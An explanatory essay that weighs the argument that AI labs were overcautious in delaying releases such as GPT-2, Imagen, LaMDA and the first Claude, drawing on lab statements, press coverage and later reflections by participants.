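# Were AI Labs Right to Delay Releasing Their Models Around 2022?

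## The argument that the caution was overstated

Between 2019 and early 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic finished models that could write text or make pictures, then kept them from the public for months or years. They gave fear of misuse as one reason. Other models of roughly similar ability came out anyway. Critics say that the predicted abuse never arrived on a large scale and that the labs had worried too much. Defenders reply that the labs faced real uncertainty, and that a precaution can be right even if nothing goes wrong.

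The disagreement still matters in practice because labs still hold models back. In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners after the model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares that decision with OpenAI's refusal in 2019 to release GPT-2, a text generator.

### The models and the ways to release them

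A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it by having it repeatedly predict the next word in a large body of writing and adjusting its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its predictions) to improve the results. To write, the program predicts a word, adds it to the text so far and predicts again. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI trained it only to predict words, yet found that it could also summarise, translate and answer questions to some degree. A tool that general has many uses, which its makers cannot easily list in advance.

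An image model turns a typed description into a picture. According to Google Research's *Imagen* page, Google's Imagen first used a language model to convert the description into numbers. A diffusion model, a program that learns to remove random noise from pictures, then used those numbers to gradually turn noise into an image 64 pixels square. Two more models enlarged the image to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side.

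Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. Four terms are enough for the cases here.

- Withholding means keeping a finished model from the public, for a time or for good. The lab can end it whenever it chooses.
- Staged release means releasing a model in steps, by size or by group of users, and watching for harm between steps. The lab can stop at any step, but it cannot retrieve a version that people have already downloaded.
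- API access, short for application programming interface, leaves the model on the developer's servers. Users send requests and get answers back, while the developer can monitor use, limit it and cut people off. A chat website gives the developer the same control.
- Open weights means publishing the parameters themselves. Anyone with the right hardware can then run or alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

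A lab can reverse a release, then, only if the parameters have not left its servers. Labs do not always control when that happens. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image model, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to publish the parameters later, but by Solaiman's account they leaked after 12 days. Meta made researchers apply for access to its language model LLaMA, and someone leaked it about a week after the announcement, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recounted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*.

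| Model | Developer | Announced | When the public could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | November 2019 (full model, open weights) |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | November 2021 (API without a waitlist) |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | March 2023 (in the chatbot Bard, by waitlist) |
| DALL·E 2 (images) | OpenAI | April 2022 | September 2022 (no waitlist) |
| Imagen (images) | Google | May 2022 | No code or public demo at announcement |
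| Stable Diffusion (images) | Stability AI | August 2022 | August 2022 (open weights) |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | November 2022 | Same day |
| LLaMA | Meta | February 2023 | Leaked about a week later |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Same day, for paying subscribers |

The last column makes the line between withheld and released models look sharper than it was. OpenAI showed DALL·E 2 to a small group of trusted users in April 2022, and a month later announced in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that it would admit up to 1,000 more people a week. By the day OpenAI dropped the waitlist, more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, according to its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Some delays also began before any announcement. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and was only beginning to deploy it around March 2023,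 according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023).

### The argument in six steps

Different critics have supplied different parts of the case against the delays. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. The labs held models back for fear of harm.
2. Developers then released comparable models.
3. No notable incident followed.
4. So earlier release would have been safe.
5. Delay had costs.
6. So the labs were wrong to delay.

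A notable incident here means documented harm that was severe or widespread and that investigators can trace to a released model. Steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 are factual claims, while steps 4 and 6 are inferences that each depend on an assumption a defender of the delays can reject.

Critics can quote the labs in support of premise 1. OpenAI attributed its decision on GPT-2 to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and Google Research cited misuse and social bias when it withheld Imagen's code. Anthropic's stated reasons had less to do with misuse. It wanted to use Claude for safety research and did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

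Premise 2 depends heavily on the word "comparable". In March 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor noted that language models only slightly less capable than LLaMA had been freely available for years, and named GPT-J, which the volunteer collective EleutherAI had published in full. The image model Stable Diffusion was also released openly while DALL·E 2 still had a waitlist. These open releases help the critics most, since a developer can do little to police a model that other people run on their own machines. But the openly released models were disproportionately the weaker ones. In Solaiman's chart of language models by size and form of release, those with fewer than six billion parameters were generally open, and large companies tended to close their more powerful systems. Despite exceptions such as Meta's OPT-175B, much of the record of unrestricted release up to 2022 concerns models smaller than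 the ones the labs were restricting.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put forward an early form of premise 3 in November 2022, while defending Galactica, a language model for scientific text whose demo Meta had withdrawn within days of launch. He pointed out that people had worried about the misuse of large language models and that it largely had not happened, as the AI researcher Andrew Ng paraphrased him in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022). Ng himself would have preferred a fuller assessment before Meta put the demo online. LeCun was speaking about two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. A year earlier, OpenAI (2021) had counted the developers using its API in the tens of thousands, so his claim rested on a much smaller population of users than the one that soon followed.

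Four months later Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point at more length. They knew of no documented malicious use of such models apart from one research study. They thought it unlikely that such use had gone unreported, since plenty of harmless or merely lazy misuse had come to light, such as students cheating on homework, a science-fiction magazine swamped by machine-written submissions, and error-filled investment advice at the news site CNET. To explain the absence, they followed the philosopher Seth Lazar in arguing that the cost of writing lies is not what limits influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The same may be true of spam, because the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for a scam.

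Narayanan and Kapoor then proposed that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use stayed conspicuously absent in the months after the LLaMA leak. They admitted that they could be wrong and took no position on whether developers should publish their models' weights. So the most careful early statement of premise 3 does not go nearly as far as the verdict in step 6.

Premise 3 is also consistent with people having tried to misuse the models. In March 2022, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* disclosed that the company had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" attempting to misuse GPT-3. Their purposes ranged well beyond the influence operations OpenAI had prepared for, and included spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI's account describes no notable incident, and in that respect it supports the critics.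 But OpenAI could stop these people because GPT-3 ran on its own servers, so critics who count GPT-3 among the releases that went well are counting one in which OpenAI controlled access.

That difficulty also affects step 4, which infers what would have happened after an early release from what happened after a late one. The inference holds only if nothing important changed in between, and OpenAI says its safeguards improved. It said that this progress, including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter, allowed it to remove the GPT-3 waitlist. It gave a similar explanation for opening access to DALL·E 2, whose filters had become better at rejecting requests for sexual and violent pictures. The critics' best answer is again Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI published with few safeguards. Ng judged that it had so far brought "great creativity and little harm",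 but he was writing only about three months after its release, a short record for a model that nobody can withdraw.

Google's co-founder spoke candidly about the costs of delay (premise 5). In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Brin (2025) told an audience at Stanford University that the company "messed up". He said it had underinvested in the technology and been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", while OpenAI "ran with it". That sounds closer to fear of embarrassment than to fear of misuse, which weakens premise 1 for Google. However, the loss Brin described fell on Google, and a rival's gain is not a loss to the public. Critics have better evidence of harm to the public from OpenAI, which wrote in 2022 that real-world use had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have done, and from Solaiman, who warned that closed models concentrate power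 in a few large companies and limit what outside researchers can examine.

The conclusion, step 6, depends on what "wrong" means. It can mean that the delay turned out to be unnecessary (an ex post judgement) or that the labs chose badly given what they knew at the time (an ex ante judgement). Steps 1 to 5 mostly address the first meaning, but a charge of bad judgement requires the second.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, says the company treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. It attributes this to an older belief that artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people at all cognitive tasks, would arrive in one sudden jump. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, took this as an admission that the fears had proved overblown. But OpenAI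 called its caution large for the model, and did not discuss whether the feared misuse had occurred.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, rejected even the milder version. He replied that no part of the decision had rested on a belief in a sudden jump. OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, he said, and many security experts had thanked it. He worried that the post implied a standard of proof under which a lab keeps shipping unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. His objection is to step 6. One can grant that nothing bad happened after GPT-2 and still hold that a lab should not need proof of disaster before it slows down.

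### Two questions in one

The question of whether early caution caused any observed harm combines two issues that need different evidence.

Someone who asks whether the caution was overstated may want to know whether the feared harms were ever observed. Premise 3 addresses this question, and the evidence would come from incident reports, court cases and the records of companies that catch abusers of the released models. The person may also be asking whether the caution itself caused harm, for example to users who went without a helpful tool or researchers who could not study a model. Premise 5 depends on these losses, which are harder to find because hardly anyone reports missing something they never had.

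Whether the feared harms appeared and whether the delay hurt the public are separate questions. If the harms never appeared and the delay did the public little harm, the caution was unnecessary, but "wrong" would be a harsh word for it. If the harms did appear and the delay also hurt the public significantly, premise 3 would fail and premise 5 would stand, and the dispute would be over which harm was greater. Harm may also be absent because the caution worked. When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, nine months after announcing it, the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in its *GPT-2 1.5B release* and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. That is evidence about whether the feared harms had appeared, but not about whether the nine-month wait left anyone worse off.

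## The GPT-2 precedent of 2019

GPT-2's delay is the best documented of the early ones. OpenAI gave its reasons when it announced the model, asked outside researchers to study possible misuse while it waited, and published their findings. Other groups tried to copy the model in the meantime. Five years later, one of the people behind the decision reviewed what he and his colleagues had got right and wrong.

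### What OpenAI wrote and what the headlines said

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI listed the malicious uses it could imagine for GPT-2: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the training data. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said during tests, his colleagues had "quickly discovered it's possible to generate malicious-esque content quite easily", according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish*.

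OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model, but thought that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give people more time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI also expected that AI researchers would one day need rules about what to publish, and hoped its experiment would give them a case to debate.

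The next day the Independent ran Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019). OpenAI's post had not claimed this. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, the company said it did not know whether this particular model was dangerous. Its concern was with text generators in general. The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?* reported that Clark said OpenAI was "not sounding the alarm" yet, though two or three more years of progress might change that.

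The Next Web still put part of the blame on OpenAI. Before the announcement, the company had sent selected journalists an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models, and many headlines conflated the two. The phrase stuck. Critics can refute the headline by showing that GPT-2 was harmless, but that doesn't refute OpenAI, which had claimed only that it could not rule out harm.

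### The reaction

Many machine learning researchers criticised the decision, while people who worked on AI policy largely welcomed it, according to a look back at 2019 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The split was partly due to the customs of machine learning research. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews, describes a field whose members expected one another to publish their software along with their papers, so that others could check the results and build on them. OpenAI had broken that rule and had shown the large model to journalists first. Some suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

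The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made a more careful complaint. It took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticized how the company had done so. OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers without rigorously assessing them, and outsiders could not assess them without the model. EFF also objected to the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. There, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker, waits for a repair and then publishes. With fake news, there is no maker to tell and no repair to wait for, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model.

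Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for full release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Society has to restrict access to bombs because knowing about them doesn't protect anyone, he argued, but deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. In his view, Photoshop did little damage because everyone has heard of it. Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to abuse. In OpenAI's showpiece, a news story about unicorns, the animals had a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

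*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument also covers only some of what OpenAI feared, since automated abuse hurts its target even if the target knows a machine wrote it.

Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, considered what the delay would achieve in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He estimated that training a copy would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that after trial and error, and would probably take another organisation at least a couple of months. He thought it valuable that this gave people some time to prepare. But $100,000 is little money for a government that wants to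 sway a foreign election, and a lot for the small organisations that might defend against it. Howard concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It first used the term "staged release" in a May update, when it published the second version. Miles Brundage's later description of an incremental release therefore fits what OpenAI did from May onward better than what it announced in February. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

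| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Approximate share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | None given |
| May | 355 million | A quarter | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | Half | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | All | 6.91 |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Before each release, OpenAI considered the next version's marginal risk, meaning the harm it would add beyond what people could already do with other tools. In May it considered, among other things, how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. It concluded that many groups could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter version.

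Between releases, OpenAI's policy team watched online forums for signs that anyone planned to abuse the model. It sorted possible abusers into three tiers. People in the lowest tier had little skill and few resources. Those in the middle could program well enough to build something like a spam tool. Those at the top were advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups, often working for a state, that pursue a goal over a long period.

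By November OpenAI had seen some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. Its technical report acknowledged that the top tier of actors is notoriously hard to observe. A state agency has no reason to discuss its plans on a public forum, as amateurs may do. The monitoring was therefore most informative about the people least able to run a large campaign, and could reveal little about the foreign power that worried Howard.

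OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers would believe GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the stories before readers saw them, to imitate how a disinformation team might work. The result therefore does not show that GPT-2 could produce convincing news without a human editor, and OpenAI had said in February that getting a good sample usually took a few tries.

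The scores in the table come from a later Cornell survey, and they influenced the final decision. Doubling the model from 355 to 774 million parameters raised its credibility score by 0.65 points. Doubling it again added only 0.19. OpenAI said the small second gain made it more inclined to release the full version. By the same measure, most of the persuasive power OpenAI had been holding back was already public in August.

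Researchers at a centre for the study of terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on chosen texts) to write propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Their success showed that an extremist group with some technical skill could do the same, though they did not find a group that had done so.

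The work on detection was the least encouraging. In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s and did worse on fine-tuned models. A detector that misjudges 5% of a million human-written posts would wrongly flag 50,000 of them, while one that is 99.9% accurate would wrongly flag 1,000. In November OpenAI published a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, and said this was not good enough to use alone. It also conceded that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

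### The copies

By August 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, though none had yet released a full-size version to the public.

Connor Leahy, a student, nearly became the first to publish a reproduction of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On 6 June 2019 he announced that he had reproduced it and planned to publish it on 1 July, and he asked anyone who disagreed to change his mind. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and a Google programme had given him free computing for the training. Clark and two other OpenAI employees talked with him for an hour but didn't persuade him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, later persuaded him. Within a week of his first announcement, Leahy said he would keep the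 model private.

Leahy still stood by most of his earlier arguments about GPT-2, but his view of the precedent had changed. In an essay quoted in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* on the forum LessWrong, he reasoned that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns, even when those concerns proved mistaken. He argued that if they punished each other for waiting, the result would be "a race to the bottom".

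Leahy's copy turned out to be poor. His *Addendum* compared the two models on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. On one standard test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47 (lower is better). He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in February. Commenters on LessWrong called his restraint symbolic, and as a safety measure it was. But it was also an attempt to set a norm, and others made similar choices. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, counted it among several cases of OpenAI's influence, along with the decisions by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington to hold back the large versions of their text generator, Grover, and by the start-up AI21 Labs to release only a 345-million-parameter version of its model. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication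 Norms*, Crootof (2019) thought such norms were worth having because publication is irreversible, but she warned that a lab could use safety as a pretext for keeping valuable work to itself.

A group at Brown University disagreed with OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2, and by the end of August had published a full-size copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to reproduce, and that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had reproduced much of it. They put the computing cost at about $50,000, as Howard had, and reported results similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They also saw publication as a defence, because a model that writes fake text is good at recognising it. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported Cohen as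 saying that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

The delay therefore kept a model of this quality from the public for about six months, three times Howard's minimum, and restricted very little after that. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute had taken the same approach with Grover, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

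### Clark's reckoning in 2024

Clark returned to the subject in his newsletter after moving to Anthropic. In *Import AI 375*, he wrote that the predicted misuses had "absolutely" happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and so far with less effect than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models had probably been filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had left off its list of malicious uses.

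He thought he and his colleagues had worried about the wrong kind of user. They had asked what an evil OpenAI would do with GPT-2, when few organisations had OpenAI's skills and resources. Misuse spread once simple interfaces such as ChatGPT let people without those skills use the models. This helps explain why the forum monitoring found people discussing misuse but not acting on it. It also means that the lack of observed misuse of GPT-2 is limited evidence about later chatbots, which anyone could use.

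Clark wrote that people who understand a technology may correctly foresee how others will abuse it, but have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and with how much damage. That is a serious weakness in an argument for acting now. However, he may remember himself as somewhat more alarmed than he was. In 2024 he recalled that he had seen the dangers as "imminent and significant", but in February 2019 he had said that it was too early to sound the alarm.

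Clark's criticism of the evidence is harder to answer, and more specific than OpenAI's 2025 remark about "outsized caution". He wrote that OpenAI had not run enough experiments to support each of its warnings. It had compared machine-written news with real news, but had not tested its claim about impersonation. EFF had made much the same complaint within weeks of the announcement.

Clark also suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led people to build and release more copies than if OpenAI had published it, because they saw the company break with custom and wanted to prove it wrong. The Brown group fits this account, since it gave OpenAI's refusal to release the largest model as its reason for starting. Grover, which Clark also cites, is a poor example because its makers followed OpenAI and held back their large versions too. The delay seems to have provoked some researchers and persuaded others,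 and nobody knows how many copies would have appeared without it.

Last, Clark considered what would have happened if OpenAI had managed to keep such models scarce. He took an estimate that GPT-2 had cost $50,000 to train and doubled it to be cautious, then doubled his 2024 figure of $250 as well. The price had fallen 200-fold in five years. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the new cost at around $20. Clark concluded that "you cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in half a decade. That is a strong argument against trying to suppress a model permanently, but a weaker one against a delay of a few months, which can be useful if people spend the time preparing.

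By 2024 Clark had become wary of several proposals for regulating AI, including licences for developers, because he feared giving governments powers they would not hand back. But he still supported a recommendation in the original GPT-2 post that governments should measure what AI systems can do and track their effects on society, though he had forgotten the post included it.

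## Why Google, Anthropic and OpenAI held models back in 2022

In 2019 OpenAI published a list of the abuses it feared from GPT-2. The delays around 2022 are harder to explain, because researchers, executives and former employees gave different reasons at different times. Premise 1 of the critics' argument is that the labs acted from "fear of harm", a phrase that could cover at least four motives.

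| Motive | What the lab fears | What should end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People using the model to deceive, harass or exploit others | Better safeguards, or signs that abuse is rare |
| Reputation | Embarrassing output that costs the company trust or revenue | Public tolerance of mistakes, or a rival's success |
| A race | Competitors rushing out more powerful models in response | A rival starting the race anyway |
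| An unfinished or costly product | Poor answers, or too little computing power to serve everyone | A better or cheaper model |

What a company waited for before releasing a model is harder to disguise than its reasons for waiting. Among the stated reasons, those that people wrote down before ChatGPT's success in November 2022 are better evidence than those they recalled later, when they had a missed opportunity to explain.

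Bias is hard to place in the table. An image model that draws nearly every lawyer as a white man may hurt people even if nobody misuses it. Its developer may also see the bias as a defect to fix before launch, but it is still a harm to the public.

### Imagen, Parti and MusicLM

Google's reasons for holding back its image models are the most clearly documented, because the researchers explained each decision in the paper that introduced the model. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (May 2022), the Imagen team named harassment and misinformation as possible malicious uses and said such concerns had informed their decision not to release code or a public demo.

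The Imagen team devoted more space to their training data than to bad actors, though. They had trained Imagen on about 860 million captioned pictures, nearly half of them from LAION, a public collection gathered from the web. Outside researchers had audited one version of LAION and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The team said this finding had informed their judgement that the model was "not suitable for public use at this time". In their own small tests, Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

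Imagen was also worse at drawing people than other subjects. When raters chose the more realistic of an Imagen picture and a real photograph, they picked Imagen's about 39% of the time, or about 44% when captions mentioning people were excluded. The team listed this weakness among the limitations that guided their decision to hold the model back. But quality can't have been the main obstacle, because raters preferred Imagen's pictures to those of DALL·E 2, which OpenAI had begun showing to outside users the month before.

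A month later, another Google team introduced Parti, an image model with up to 20 billion parameters, in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022). They thought people could mistake its output for real photographs, and worried about deepfakes, which are fabricated pictures or recordings of real people. An invisible watermark could help people check whether Parti had made a picture. But the team pointed out that this might not help someone whose likeness had appeared in a picture without their consent. They advised against using Parti to make images of people, and used animals instead in many of their own examples. (Bears, wombats and raccoons worked better than fish, probably because their paws look more like hands.)

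The Parti team withheld the model, code and data "at this time", and planned to work on filters for prompts and images. But the team had also made Parti harder to release. After heavily filtering its main training data to remove sexual material, they trained it further on the LAION collection to improve its performance, and as a result it sometimes produced sexual images. That choice was reasonable for a research project but would have been odd if the team had been preparing a public launch. The Imagen team also described products for ordinary users as largely outside the scope of their work. Google withheld both models, but neither team seems to have had a product ready to ship.

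Google's researchers gave a different main reason for withholding MusicLM, which turns written descriptions into music. In *MusicLM* (2023), published that January, they worried about "potential misappropriation of creative content". To measure the risk, they gave the first stage of the model up to ten seconds of a piece from its training data and checked whether the five seconds it generated next matched the original. They found exact matches in less than 0.2% of cases and approximate matches in about 1%.

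Those are small numbers, and the closest approximate matches tended to be sequences with little variety, where a resemblance means less. The test also started from music the model had been trained on, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get a copy. The researchers still called for more work on the risks and wrote that they had "no plans to release models at this point". Copying could have harmed musicians, who might also have sued Google. The researchers mentioned only the risk to creative work, but a company would have had reason to worry about lawsuits too.

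In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted that February, Jack Clark complained that the future had arrived but was "locked up in a datacenter", where small groups of people experimented with it and were afraid to use their own power. Clark had helped withhold GPT-2 and was by then a co-founder of Anthropic, which had not yet opened Claude to the public.

### LaMDA and Google's reputation

LaMDA began as Meena, a chatbot that the engineer Daniel De Freitas started as a side project at Google. His team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to a 2023 account by Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. After the refusal, Noam Shazeer, who co-invented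 the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA.

The technical paper *LaMDA* (2022) gave Google reason to hesitate. Raters could trace only 73.2% of the model's responses about the outside world to a known source. When the researchers had LaMDA play Mount Everest and teach facts about the mountain, about 30% of its responses contained facts that the raters couldn't trace. The team also asked people to provoke unsafe answers, but most of them found common problems and missed the rare ones, which could be the most serious.

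The researchers warned that someone could use a model like LaMDA to imitate a particular person's way of talking, to damage that person's reputation or spread misinformation. But they didn't announce a decision to withhold LaMDA. They described it as a recipe from which Google could eventually make "production-ready versions". The paper therefore supports two explanations for the delay, that Google feared misuse and that the product was unfinished. It doesn't mention Google's reputation, but a research paper is an unlikely place to discuss that.

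Google's executives discussed their caution about releasing a chatbot with staff in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT appeared. At a company meeting, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had already had LaMDA for a while. Entrepreneur reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that he and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said a chatbot's mistakes could make people trust Google's other products less. Dean also mentioned bias, toxicity and safety. His example of a made-up answer was a chatbot insisting that elephants lay the largest eggs (9to5Google, *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023*, 2022), a mistake that would embarrass a search company but hardly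 hurt anyone.

All three outlets relied on CNBC's report of the meeting, so they count as one source. The report is good evidence because it records what Google's leaders told their own employees within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. But Dean and Pichai were answering worried staff, and had reason to present Google's slowness as caution.

Current and former employees similarly told Fox Business that years of controversy had made executives wary of what a public demo could do to Google's reputation and to its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. One such controversy involved Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed that LaMDA was sentient and whom Google later fired. Lemoine said the company had considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but decided against it after his conclusions caused an internal dispute. He is not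 a neutral witness, but if he is right, embarrassment influenced that decision more than any danger to users did. Google's spokesman instead pointed to the gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely use every day.

Shazeer and De Freitas had left by then. They had tried to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, add it to Google's voice assistant and release a public demo. Pichai personally asked them to stay but did not promise a release. They quit in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. It opened to the public in September 2022, and families later linked its chatbots to the deaths of teenagers.

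Character.AI's founders became blunter over time about why they had left Google. In October 2022 they told a reporter that they wanted to get the technology to as many people as possible, and Shazeer spoke of millions of isolated people who needed someone to talk to. The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi* pointed out that they had also co-written the LaMDA paper and its list of risks. A year later, in the interview *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (2023), Shazeer said there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". He was speaking to a venture capital firm that had invested in Character.AI, and both benefited from portraying large companies as timid and start-ups as bold. But Sergey Brin, who had no start-up to promote, said much the same in 2025 when he recalled Google's fear that chatbots would say dumb things. Google hired the pair back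 in August 2024, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Google’s hiring of Character.AI’s founders is the latest sign*.

The way the delay ended also suggests that reputation was a reason for it. In August 2022 Google let the public try LaMDA, but only in three narrow demonstrations. It announced Bard, a general chatbot built on the same technology, in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Google's executives acknowledged that such systems still invented answers. The company told Fox Business that, with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

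A more charitable explanation is that ChatGPT's release lowered the added risk of releasing LaMDA, because anyone who wanted to misuse a chatbot already had one. A company that sincerely feared misuse could therefore have changed its mind then. But Google did not give this reason, and it fits poorly with what Dean had told the staff.

Google had good reason to fear for its reputation. In February 2023, Google and Microsoft both previewed chatbots that made factual errors in the demonstrations, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations after users reported disturbing replies. Google's caution could also benefit users. People use Google to find out what is true, so a company guarding its reputation for accuracy will also protect them from some false answers. It has less reason to protect them from harms that nobody will trace back to it.

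### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

All of Anthropic's explanations for holding Claude back came after ChatGPT's release. In a 2023 statement, the company said it wanted to put safety research first and avoid speeding up AI progress. It added that it had begun to deploy Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" was smaller.

In the same statement, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the systems then available posed "an imminent concern". So it seems to have held Claude back mainly because it feared what other companies would do once they had seen it, rather than because users might do serious harm with it.

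Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, and chose to keep testing Claude internally. Amodei said in 2024 that he suspected this had been right, "but it's not totally clear-cut". He compared the choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In this comparison, a lab that waits is cooperating, and a rival that doesn't wait gains commercially.

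Amodei repeated this account on a podcast in February 2026. NDTV quoted him as saying Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race and not give us enough time" to build such systems safely. He said that once another company had released its model, the race had begun and Anthropic could release Claude too. He thought that "probably the world gained a few months", at a high commercial cost to his company.

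These accounts agree on the main points, and they fit what Anthropic did, which was to launch Claude after a rival had launched first. But the story has become more valuable to the company since then. In 2023 it was a few lines in a description of Anthropic's research. By 2024, according to Perrigo, many people who worked on AI safety saw the decision to hold Claude back as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money and acclaim. That reputation gives Anthropic a reason to remember its motives as simpler than they were.

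The accounts also differ on when Claude was trained. Anthropic said it trained the first version in the spring of 2022, while Perrigo wrote that training finished that summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release. They may have been referring to different versions. The public waited most of a year for Claude by Anthropic's dates, or little more than six months by Perrigo's.

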